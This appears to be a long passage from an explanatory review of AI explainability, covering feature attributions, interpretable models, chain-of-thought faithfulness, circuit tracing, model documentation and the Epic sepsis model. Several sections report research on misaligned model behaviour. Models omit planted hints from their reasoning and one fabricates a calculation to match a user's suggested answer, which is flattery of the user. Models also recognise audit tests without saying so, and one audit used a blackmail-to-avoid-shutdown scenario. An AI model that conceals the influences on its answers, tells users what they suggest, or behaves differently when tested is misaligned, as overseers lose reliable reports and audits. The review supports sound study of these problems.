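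*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what an attribution reveals about a model that wasn't built to mislead. Its theorem covers methods, including SHAP, whose contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline and which treat each feature separately when the model does. If the model could be any member of a reasonably rich class, such as neural networks, then any attribution is compatible with any behaviour of the model near the applicant. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore can't do better than guessing whether a small rise in income would raise or lower the score.

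A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the predicted risk depends only on income, the average is 10 per cent, and this applicant's is 18. Income must receive all 8 points of the difference because it is the only feature. But the predicted risk might fall steadily as income rises, or it might climb for the next $5,000 and then drop. Income receives 8 points either way, but the applicant needs opposite advice, because a small raise would lower his predicted risk in the first case and increase it in the second.

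The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for real models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, then checked the predictions by changing the feature and running the network. SHAP came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. All of these methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly, so the result is no reason to distrust attributions for a simple scorecard.

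Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to decide on the question and then test the model directly. If the officer wants to know what would happen with another $5,000 of income, the vendor can change that entry and run the model again. Harder questions need more runs. They estimate that it would take about 20,000 runs to check whether a 5 per cent change in any of ten features could move the output by more than 1 per cent, with a detection rate above 90 per cent. This assumes that the model's output doesn't change too abruptly.

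Different methods can also produce conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had often seen this happen. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and towards approving it in another.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. Disagreement was stronger on German credit data, with 20 features, than on COMPAS data, with seven, and it tended to be at least as strong for a neural network as for logistic regression. For news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the most important words. Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. A method that reports 12 and 18 points for the loan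 applicant and one that reports 16 and 22 are both right in this sense. But users seldom know what a method measures. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86 per cent of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way of choosing.

More recently, Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured how wrong the methods are in one setting. One of their ten models was additive, meaning that it computes its score by adding up a separate curve for each feature and some terms for pairs of features. Anyone can read the exact importance of each feature from such a model, so the researchers could check the rankings from LIME and a version of SHAP against the true ones. SHAP put about 86 per cent of feature pairs in the right order after 25 samples and about 94 per cent after 500. LIME stayed at about 81 per cent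 however many samples it used, and only about six of the ten features it ranked highest were in the true top ten.

That is worse than the result Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016, when LIME recovered over 90 per cent of the features that mattered in small text classifiers. The older test, however, scored explanations of single predictions, while the newer one scored rankings for a whole population. LIME's coefficients also don't measure quite the same thing as the additive model's importances, which may account for part of the gap. SHAP's results are good enough for a developer looking for the main influences on a model. They are less reassuring for a lender that must give a refused applicant the principal reasons, because one wrong swap near the top of the list changes the reasons given.

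A faithful explanation may still not help anyone. Kenny and colleagues argue that researchers rely too heavily on internal measures, such as how few features a counterfactual changes. They propose scoring an explanation by whether it helps a person do a particular task, such as repairing a model or deciding when to follow its predictions.

### Reading the model instead

Rudin would avoid these problems by using models that people can read directly. She argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be the same model, so the bank wouldn't need the black box. An explanation that matches 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. Afroogh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and would put more effort into having experts verify a system's outputs.

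The argument is strong against treating an approximation as a full account of a model, but weaker against using one to look for faults, because a summary can leave out most of a model and still reveal that it relies on message headers. Rudin concedes something close to this in discussing a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which referred to the type of equipment. She says that even an explanation of the black box would have exposed the problem.

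Her positive case is that high-stakes decisions about people rarely need a black box. The rule list that she sets against COMPAS predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm found these rules by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

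When λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds another rule only if that rule removes at least one error per hundred cases. Finding the best list is computationally hard, although finding this one took under a minute.

A short model also leaves less room for typing errors. If each of the roughly 130 entries on a COMPAS form has a 1 per cent chance of an error, independently of the others, about 73 per cent of completed forms would contain at least one. A judge who can read a model's rules can also see what they omit. According to Rudin, COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this.

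Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate on data that come as a table of meaningful features, and the heart attack study supports her. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, the additive model of Bin Tareaf and colleagues scored 0.843, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.8405, and the best of the ten models scored 0.844. The choice of features mattered far more. When the researchers removed two that tend to follow from heart disease (a previous diagnosis of angina or coronary disease, and a chest scan), every model's score fell by about 0.05.

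Other results are less favourable to readable models. *XNNTab* (2025) reports a neural network that outperformed them on nearly all the tabular datasets tested, although logistic regression equalled it on one. Its designers also built the network to be interpretable, so the result supports better readable models as much as it supports black boxes. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets, but deep neural networks generally do best where data are plentiful. Rudin herself accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can make those models partly readable too.

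Readability is also a matter of degree. Additive models are known as "glass boxes" because a person can plot every curve. But Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the plots for pairs of features are often too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or check against what is known about the field. Koike restricts each plot to a simple bell-like shape. On six datasets, this gave about the same accuracy as standard additive models without pairs and close to that of the more complicated ones with pairs. Making the plots readable sometimes reduced accuracy on those datasets, but only slightly.

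Rudin's position is more convincing for the bank, whose data are a table of incomes and payment records, and it is easy to test. She proposes requiring anyone who sells a black box for high-stakes decisions to report how accurate a readable model is on the same task. If a one-page scorecard's accuracy is within a fraction of a percentage point of the vendor's model, the officer has little reason to accept a score she can't check. But a scorecard can't draft the letter to a refused applicant. The bank would need a language model for that, which has too many parameters for anyone to read but can write reasons for its answers.

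## Can a language model's written reasoning or its internals show why it gave an answer?

The bank could give a language model the applicant's file and ask it to recommend a decision and draft the letter. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written. A feature attribution explains one score with a short list of facts. A 300-word letter would need several hundred lists, each covering every word of the file and of the letter so far. One list might correctly show that "unable" depended mainly on "regret" a few words earlier, but that wouldn't tell the officer why the model recommended a refusal. The recommendation may have depended on an intermediate result that the model computed from several pages and never wrote down.

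She usually sees more text instead. Before its answer, the model may write out a series of reasoning steps, which researchers call a "chain of thought". It may also cite sources in the answer, and justify the answer afterwards if she asks. Many researchers treat the chain of thought as a record of how the model reached its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. They found that 21.7 per cent based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that it is such a record, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

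### Planting a hint

A faithful explanation, as Barez and colleagues use the term, can leave out most of the internal arithmetic but must include every causally important factor. Since nobody knows in advance which factors mattered, researchers add one themselves:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as a remark that a professor believes it is C.
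3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

In the bank's case, the hint could be a line in the file saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. If that line changes the model's answer from approval to refusal, but the written reasoning mentions only a short credit history, the officer gets an explanation that omits the deciding factor.

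Barez and colleagues describe an early study from 2023 in which Turpin and colleagues arranged the answer options so that the correct one always appeared in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position, but their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for it, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent.

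In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested two models trained to reason in writing before answering. According to Barez and colleagues, the reasoning acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Models without this training probably acknowledge hints even less often. In another experiment Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked the training.

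Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that all pointed to wrong answers. Hints in the text changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it.

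How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They acknowledged a supposed leak from the answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9 per cent, and a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation 35.5 per cent. The last two are closer to what a bank's files contain, such as a senior colleague's view or a previous decision.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this experiment, almost double its rate in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted more answers as acknowledgements, and that the model itself may have changed. When he replaced the judge, which was another language model, with a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models, the overall rate rose to 82.6 per cent, and Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent.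 The results are good evidence that omissions are common, but a poor basis for choosing between vendors' models.

An officer who reads only the final answer sees even less. A simple keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts and 28.6 per cent of the answers that followed them. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B were 93 per cent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint. The hint was mentioned only in the reasoning in 55.4 per cent of these cases, and in neither the reasoning nor the answer in 11.8 per cent. Keyword searches count reasoning that mentions a hint only to dismiss it, so they probably overstate somewhat how often the reasoning reveals a hint's influence.

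### Does leaving out the hint make the reasoning false?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test confuses incomplete accounts with unfaithful ones. A neural network performs a huge number of operations in parallel, and any readable summary has to omit most of them. Zaman and Srivastava ran the test on three small models, and at least 80 per cent of the reasoning was classed as unfaithful in every setting. They then used other methods to examine the failures.

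Replacing the entire reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent of cases in one setting. Another check altered a model's parameters to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time. For the smallest model, at least half of the reasoning texts that this check could evaluate contained a step that affected the answer. The written reasoning therefore influenced some answers, even though it omitted the hint.

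Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had nearly a 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two had less than a 50 per cent chance. Extra attempts barely raised this chance when the hint was a metadata tag or a pattern of black squares.

As the objection shows, a missing hint does not prove that the whole text is a fabrication. But this is less reassuring for the officer, because she reads one explanation rather than 16. If that explanation leaves out the manager's note, she will look for the problem in the applicant's credit history.

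The two sides partly measure different things. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires faithful reasoning to be sufficient for the answer, complete, and necessary, meaning that changing the reasoning would change the answer. It notes that a text can meet one of these conditions but not the others. The hint test checks for completeness, while the three dots check for necessity.

### Tasks that need the written steps

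Written reasoning should be more informative when a model can't reach the answer without it. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue. If the final answer was still right, the altered step had not determined it.

When an error was planted in its written reasoning, Google's small model Gemma-2-9B gave a wrong answer as a result in 3.9 per cent of cases on school mathematics problems, 22.3 per cent on general knowledge exam questions, and 40.9 per cent on hard reasoning tasks. Its ordinary accuracy on the three sets was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 per cent, so the written steps mattered more as the questions became harder for it. The rate also rose sixteenfold, to 64.5 per cent, between school mathematics and a harder arithmetic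 task when Jia and Mu planted numerical errors in both. This suggests that the trend was not due only to the different kinds of error planted in the three sets.

A low rate of errors carried forward may mean that the text doesn't affect the answer, or that the model is good at recovering from mistakes. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning carried fewer errors forward than the other models, which is desirable in a system people rely on. The experiment can show that the answer depends on a step, but not that the step describes the computation inside the network.

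Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from its *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They compared the probe with a second language model that read only the reasoning written so far. On fairly easy exam questions, the probe could often identify the answer from the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, both started near chance and improved together.

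The paper compared how quickly the probe and the reader improved as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in their rates was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones, where zero means that they improved at the same pace. For GPT-OSS-120B it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so harder questions don't guarantee that the two will improve at similar rates. Some of the text also tracked real changes, since passages where the reasoning backtracked or reconsidered appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a great deal.

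These results support reading the model's reasoning more for a hard case, such as a business with three related companies and disputed accounts, than for the routine files that make up most of the officer's day. Which cases count as hard also changes as models improve. When Boppana and colleagues compared models of different sizes on the same questions, the answer was generally easier to read from the larger models' activations at the start of the reasoning. A newer model may need no written steps for a problem that its predecessor had to work through in writing.

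### Tracing a computation

The study of model internals looks for the causes of an output in the network itself. Anthropic researchers published one of the most detailed methods in 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the technique, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In outline, it works as follows:

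1. A single artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a substitute for part of the network, built from "features" that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They run a prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token. This gives a graph of the computation.
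3. They remove the weaker connections and group related features by hand.
4. They return to the original model, suppress or replace a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore computed the intermediate step, Texas, although the graph also contained a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

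The same method showed that a model's explanation of a simple sum did not match the steps it had used. To add 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its written explanation was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to describe arithmetic by imitating the explanations in its training text but learns to do arithmetic through a different process, and nothing in that training makes the two agree.

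The researchers also gave the model a problem that required finding the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and then multiplying it by 5. They told the model that the user had got 4 for the final answer. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 and then presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to reach the new one. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model did the calculation and got the right answer whatever the user suggested. A reader could not have told from the style of the text which calculation was real.

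Tracing accounts for only a small part of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and estimate that even these successes capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues report that their best substitute for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. To study one prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret those terms. Removing the weaker parts of a graph typically makes it ten times smaller, but the smaller graph explains 20 per cent less of the model's behaviour.

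The graphs also don't explain why the model draws on some earlier words and not others. In the cosine example, the graph shows that the model used the suggested 4, but not why it attended to it. Each graph explains a single token, so a full account of the refusal letter would again take hundreds of graphs.

### Reading activations before a release

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that turns activations directly into text. One copy of a model receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for a close match. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

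Those audits put a model in simulated situations where it could do harm, such as by blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. Some descriptions of its activations in that scenario included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model's text expressed no such suspicion. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs that it recognised the test 16 per cent of the time, but its written output never did. The descriptions showed such signs on 26 per cent of problems in a standard coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. This matters to anyone who relies on the audit, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

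Anthropic also tried the method on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motivation. The descriptions helped, but auditors who used them still uncovered the motivation in only 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent for auditors without them.

The descriptions can also be wrong. Some quote phrases that are not in the original text, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects more basically that training scores a description by how well the second copy can rebuild the activation, and a description can help with that without being a correct explanation. The same problem affects written reasoning, which developers first valued because it led to more right answers.

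A clean result is also weak evidence, because the method reads only one layer of the network at a time. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that this can miss information in other layers. In several test models with a secret word, the descriptions revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from the layer used in training. A version that read 28 layers together was more sensitive.

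All of this work requires access to the network's internals. An officer who uses a model through a vendor's website can't trace its computations or read its activations, and has to rely on what the developer publishes.

### Faithful accounts and checkable ones

The model's explanation of 36 + 59 misdescribed how it got the answer, but anyone who follows the steps will get 95. The explanation is *checkable*, meaning that a person can use it to test the answer without knowing how the model produced it. An account can also be faithful but useless for testing the answer. In the cosine example, the model could accurately have said that it worked backwards from the user's suggestion, but this would have given the user no reason to believe the result.

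Afroogh and colleagues favour expert verification, which tests outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes. This only helps if someone does the testing. A long, fluent explanation may simply make people more confident, as it did in an experiment that *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes.

Checking a model's cited source has limits. If the model cites the bank's lending policy, a loan officer can open it and confirm that debt repayments may not exceed 40 per cent of income. But she can't tell whether the model used that rule or found it after settling on a refusal, and the citation doesn't show whether another clause makes an exception. Tests have similar limits. If the model writes a program to calculate repayments and it gets 50 old loans right, the bank has good evidence that the program will work on similar loans, although one that only stored those 50 answers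 would also pass.

For a single decision, an explanation the user can check may be enough. Barez and colleagues discuss a medical model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it with textbook knowledge. A doctor can use the justification to confirm the diagnosis. But she can't tell from it that the model relies on resemblance to past cases, and so could misdiagnose the next patient who looks similar but has a different disease.

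Faithfulness also matters to the bank because Regulation B requires it to give the real reasons for a refusal. Suppose the manager's note caused the model to recommend a refusal, but the draft letter says that repayments would take 46 per cent of the applicant's income. The officer can confirm that figure from the applicant's payslips, and it exceeds the 40 per cent limit. If the bank adopts the model's recommendation, the letter may still give the wrong reason. But if the officer applies the limit herself and refuses the loan on that ground, she knows that the letter gives the real reason.

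## What does a user need to know about a model's purpose, makers and setting?

The officer can use a payslip to check that repayments would take 46 per cent of an applicant's income, but nothing in his file shows whether an 18 per cent risk of default is high. That depends on what the vendor counted as a default, over how many years and among which borrowers, and on how much risk the bank accepts. An 18 per cent risk is ordinary if one in five of the bank's small-business customers defaults, but alarming if one in fifty does. NIST uses the term "interpretation" for relating the score to such facts, which the officer can do only if somebody gives them to her.

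### From a number to a decision

NIST's distinction between explaining and interpreting draws on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people base decisions more on the gist of a number than on its exact value. Broniatowski describes ordinal gists, which are comparisons such as "riskier than the last applicant", and simpler categorical gists, such as "some risk" as opposed to "practically none". An officer who can fund only one of two risky applicants has to ask which is riskier, because "some risk" describes both.

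A gist can include knowledge that the number alone does not. Broniatowski imagines several classifiers that sort online behaviour into malicious and harmless, with equal numbers of each in the training data. One is right 52.4 per cent of the time and another 26.7 per cent. A novice would prefer the first, but a computer scientist would see that it is hardly better than a coin toss and that reversing all the second classifier's answers would make it 73.3 per cent accurate.

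People also attach values to the gist. In another of Broniatowski's examples, a model estimates a 5 to 10 per cent chance that a patient's respiratory infection is bacterial. An explanation would only list the symptoms and weights behind that figure. An interpretation would add that antibiotics are very unlikely to help, may have unpleasant side effects, and can promote resistance that harms other people. A doctor could accept all this and still prescribe antibiotics, on the principle that it is better to be safe than sorry.

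*Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm* (Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues, 2025) found signs of both steps among 200 British GPs (family doctors). The GPs read descriptions of nine imaginary patients with possible bowel cancer. Before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate, they rated each patient's risk as negligible, low, medium or high and said how likely they were to make an urgent referral. When a GP's rating rose by one category, the likelihood of referral rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale. GPs were also more likely to refer if they thought referral benefited patients more, or if they thought missing a cancer was much worse than referring someone unnecessarily. The algorithm's estimate did not measurably weaken these influences. However, the researchers asked about values last, so some GPs may have described their values in a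 way that fitted the referrals they had just made.

Two loan officers could likewise see the same 18 per cent and reach opposite decisions, because one fears making a bad loan and the other fears turning away a sound customer. The bank's limit of 15 per cent gives them a common standard. National guidance gives English GPs one too, by setting the threshold for urgent referral at a 3 per cent risk of cancer. A patient with a 4 per cent risk therefore qualifies, even though that risk sounds low. In an earlier experiment, described in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (2022), Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi showed 157 GPs an algorithm's scores without mentioning the threshold. Only four of the 94 who left comments mentioned it, and the researchers doubt that many GPs know it.

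### Measuring the two separately

If interpreting and explaining are separate abilities, some people should be able to make sense of a system's output without being able to describe how the system produced it. *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* (Gleaves and Broniatowski, 2024) measured each ability with its own questionnaire. People rated whether the results made sense to them on one, and whether they could explain how the system generated its output on the other. The two sets of ratings tended to rise together, but once the researchers adjusted for other differences between people, only the interpretability ratings rose with mathematical ability and confidence.

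The 205 participants, recruited online, used a tool that helps people judge whether a coordinated misinformation campaign is spreading a web link. The tool reports figures such as the share of tweets from the most active 10 per cent of accounts. Everyone received a tutorial on how the tool calculates its figures. A randomly chosen group also received a section called "The Bottom Line", which explained what a high figure suggests and what values are normal. Each participant then judged one of three links.

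People who had read the extra section distinguished more sharply between the link with no signs of coordination and the other two. They did not distinguish the clear case of coordination from the ambiguous one, which they tended to count as part of a campaign. The effect was small, and three links are not many to generalise from. Still, a bank could easily copy the idea by printing its limit and the average risk for that type of loan beside each score. As with the ambiguous link, an officer who learns only that anything above 15 per cent is "too risky" may treat 16 and 40 per cent alike.

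*Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, by Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues, describes a plan for a more demanding test with medical students and doctors. Participants would decide whether to prescribe antibiotics to eight imaginary emergency patients. A control group would have no model, and the rest would have help from one of two simple models, along with an exact description of it, its gist in computing terms or its gist in clinical terms. The researchers expected people with a weaker grasp of the gist to defer to the model more often, even when it was wrong. They had not piloted the study when they presented the plan, so this is only a prediction. The design should be able to test it, because the model's recommendation and the clinical guideline vary independently across the cases, so participants would receive both good and bad advice.

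### What the documents contain

Users usually have to find context in documents that the makers write. A *datasheet* describes why a dataset was collected, whom it covers, how it was labelled and which uses its creators advise against. A *model card* describes a trained model's intended uses, the data and measures its developers used to test it, its results for different groups of people, and its known limitations. Developers of large language models publish *system cards*, which can run to more than a hundred pages. These report tests of a model's abilities, its potential for misuse, and its behaviour in simulated situations like the blackmail scenario in Anthropic's audits.

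Article 13 of the EU AI Act will make some of this compulsory for high-risk systems, which include those that assess the creditworthiness of individuals. Providers will have to supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and how they measured it, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and the arrangements for human oversight. They will have to describe the training and test data, and the system's performance for particular groups, only "when appropriate", and to help the buyer interpret the output only "where applicable".

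Suppose the applicant is a self-employed baker. The documents would help the officer with different questions.

| Document | What the officer could learn | What she still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet for the vendor's loan data | Whose loans the vendor collected, from which years, and whether any borrowers were self-employed | How well the finished model predicts default |
| Model card for the credit model | How accurate it was for self-employed borrowers in the vendor's tests, and which uses the vendor advises against | Whether it does as well on this bank's customers |
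| System card for the language model that drafts the letter | How it performed in general tests of ability and safety | Whether it applies this bank's lending rules correctly |
| Instructions for use under Article 13 | What the credit model is for, how accurate it was in testing, and how staff should oversee it | Whether the bank has followed the instructions |

Most of the gaps in the last column concern the bank, and the makers can't fill them because they don't know the bank's customers or rules. The instructions under Article 13 also go to the organisation that uses the system, so the bank has to make sure they reach the officer.

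This information often does not reach users. Kostopoulou and colleagues (2022) report that British GPs do not routinely learn how developers built and tested the algorithms in their record systems, or how accurate those algorithms are. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of skin-disease apps with AI features that found limited validation and inconsistent disclosure of the apps' supporting evidence and regulatory status.

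### The Epic sepsis model

An accurate account of a model's test results can still mislead people who use the model somewhere else. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic had tested how well the model ranked patients at three sites and reported a result between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

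Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the model in 2021, and *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* gives their main results. The model scored 0.63. It flagged 33 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis, so a hospital that relied on it would have missed two cases in three. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had the condition, so the hospital would also have investigated about seven false alarms for every real case.

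Other hospitals had similar trouble. The systematic review combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and arrived at 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. The gap between a developer's figure and independent results can be smaller. For Epic's model of unplanned readmissions, the systematic review found 0.70 in independent tests, against 0.73 in Epic's own.

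Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the sepsis model's failure. One of its inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had noticed the problem that the score was meant to reveal. Epic had also compared the predictions with outcome labels that were not based on clinical criteria. A nurse wants to know whether a patient is developing sepsis that nobody has noticed, and a high score in Epic's tests did not show this. To discover that, she would have needed to know how Epic defined and tested success, because a list of the factors behind one patient's score would not have been enough.

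Epic released a second version in 2022. It learns from each hospital's own records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes its use of an international clinical definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, where it scored between 0.82 and 0.92. Epic's own figures were 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the results supported the developer's claim. The old version ran silently on the same patients and scored between 0.65 and 0.84, lower than the new one at every site.

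The new score still needs a lot of interpretation. Wong and colleagues calculated the threshold each health system would need to catch 60 per cent of its sepsis cases. It was 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. At these thresholds, a patient with a score of 30 would set off an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not in Cleveland or Atlanta.

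Most alerts would also be false. Of every 1,000 patients in the Michigan analysis, about 41 had sepsis. The model would flag 25 of them, along with some 163 patients who did not have it, so 13 per cent of the flagged patients would have sepsis. At the other sites the figure was 20 to 26 per cent. The model recalculates its scores every 15 minutes. If each score is judged separately, by whether sepsis began within the next four hours, the figure falls to between 2 and 4 per cent. These results also leave out between 10 and 30 per cent of sepsis cases at each site, because the patients became ill within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. Epic recommends ignoring the scores of such patients.

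According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version of its sepsis model by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one. A nurse who hears that the model now works well therefore has to find out which version her hospital runs. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to test the model on their own patients, and note that hospitals commonly install such tools without doing so. A bank can run a similar test on its past loans.

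### Does context change what people do?

Some researchers want hospitals to attach a one-page "model facts" label to each algorithm, like the leaflet in a box of medicine. Kostopoulou and colleagues tested something similar in 2022, when they gave half of their 157 GPs a short text about the cancer algorithm. The text said that the algorithm was an aid to referral decisions and explained what its score meant. It also said that the developers had used the records of 2.5 million patients, and that in a separate test the algorithm had distinguished patients with cancer from those without about 90 per cent of the time. Of the 80 GPs who read the text, 78 said it made sense and 72 said they would trust the algorithm's estimates.

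The text had no detectable effect on the GPs' decisions. Both groups saw 20 imaginary patients, and overall the GPs changed how inclined they were to refer in 26 per cent of cases and reversed their decision in 3 per cent. Those who had read the text ended up liking the algorithm slightly more, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

This is weaker evidence against labels than it seems. The researchers treated the algorithm's score as the correct risk for every patient, so the GPs had no wrong scores to catch. The text also contained no warnings. The study therefore could not show whether a label can help doctors reject a bad score, for instance by stating that the developers had not tested the algorithm on patients under 30.

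Stated accuracy seems to matter less once people have seen a system at work. Ventura and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which observed accuracy often outweighed stated accuracy, although early information could also shape later impressions. Favouring observed accuracy is not always sensible. If the vendor tested its model on 10,000 loans to similar borrowers, the officer should give that result more weight than the last dozen loans she remembers.

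Ventura and colleagues' own experiment is the most direct test of telling ordinary users about a model's limitations. They showed 418 people in the UK a system that assesses photographs of skin lesions for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. For each of 15 lesions, participants saw a melanoma score, a second score for the first score's likely reliability, and a map of the image areas that had influenced the model. Before starting, one group saw no examples, a second saw examples in which the model was confident, a third saw examples in which it was unconfident, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the result a great deal.

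A check afterwards confirmed that people had noticed the warning, but it had no reliable effect on their general trust in the system, measured with a standard questionnaire. There were some differences in how people rated individual predictions, mainly between the group with the warning and the group with no examples. The group with the warning had also seen examples, so the warning alone may not explain these differences. It made no difference whether the examples showed the model at its most or least confident.

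The researchers conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had read beforehand. Each participant saw one of five sets of lesions, and the model performed better on some sets than on others. The choice of set accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in how far people's ratings of individual predictions were from the model's actual performance. The introductory information added about 3 per cent. But part of this difference comes from the measure itself, because someone who rated every prediction 70 out of 100 would look well calibrated with one set and badly calibrated with another. For the ratings themselves, the choice of set accounted for 6.4 per cent of the variation and the introductory information for 5.4 per cent.

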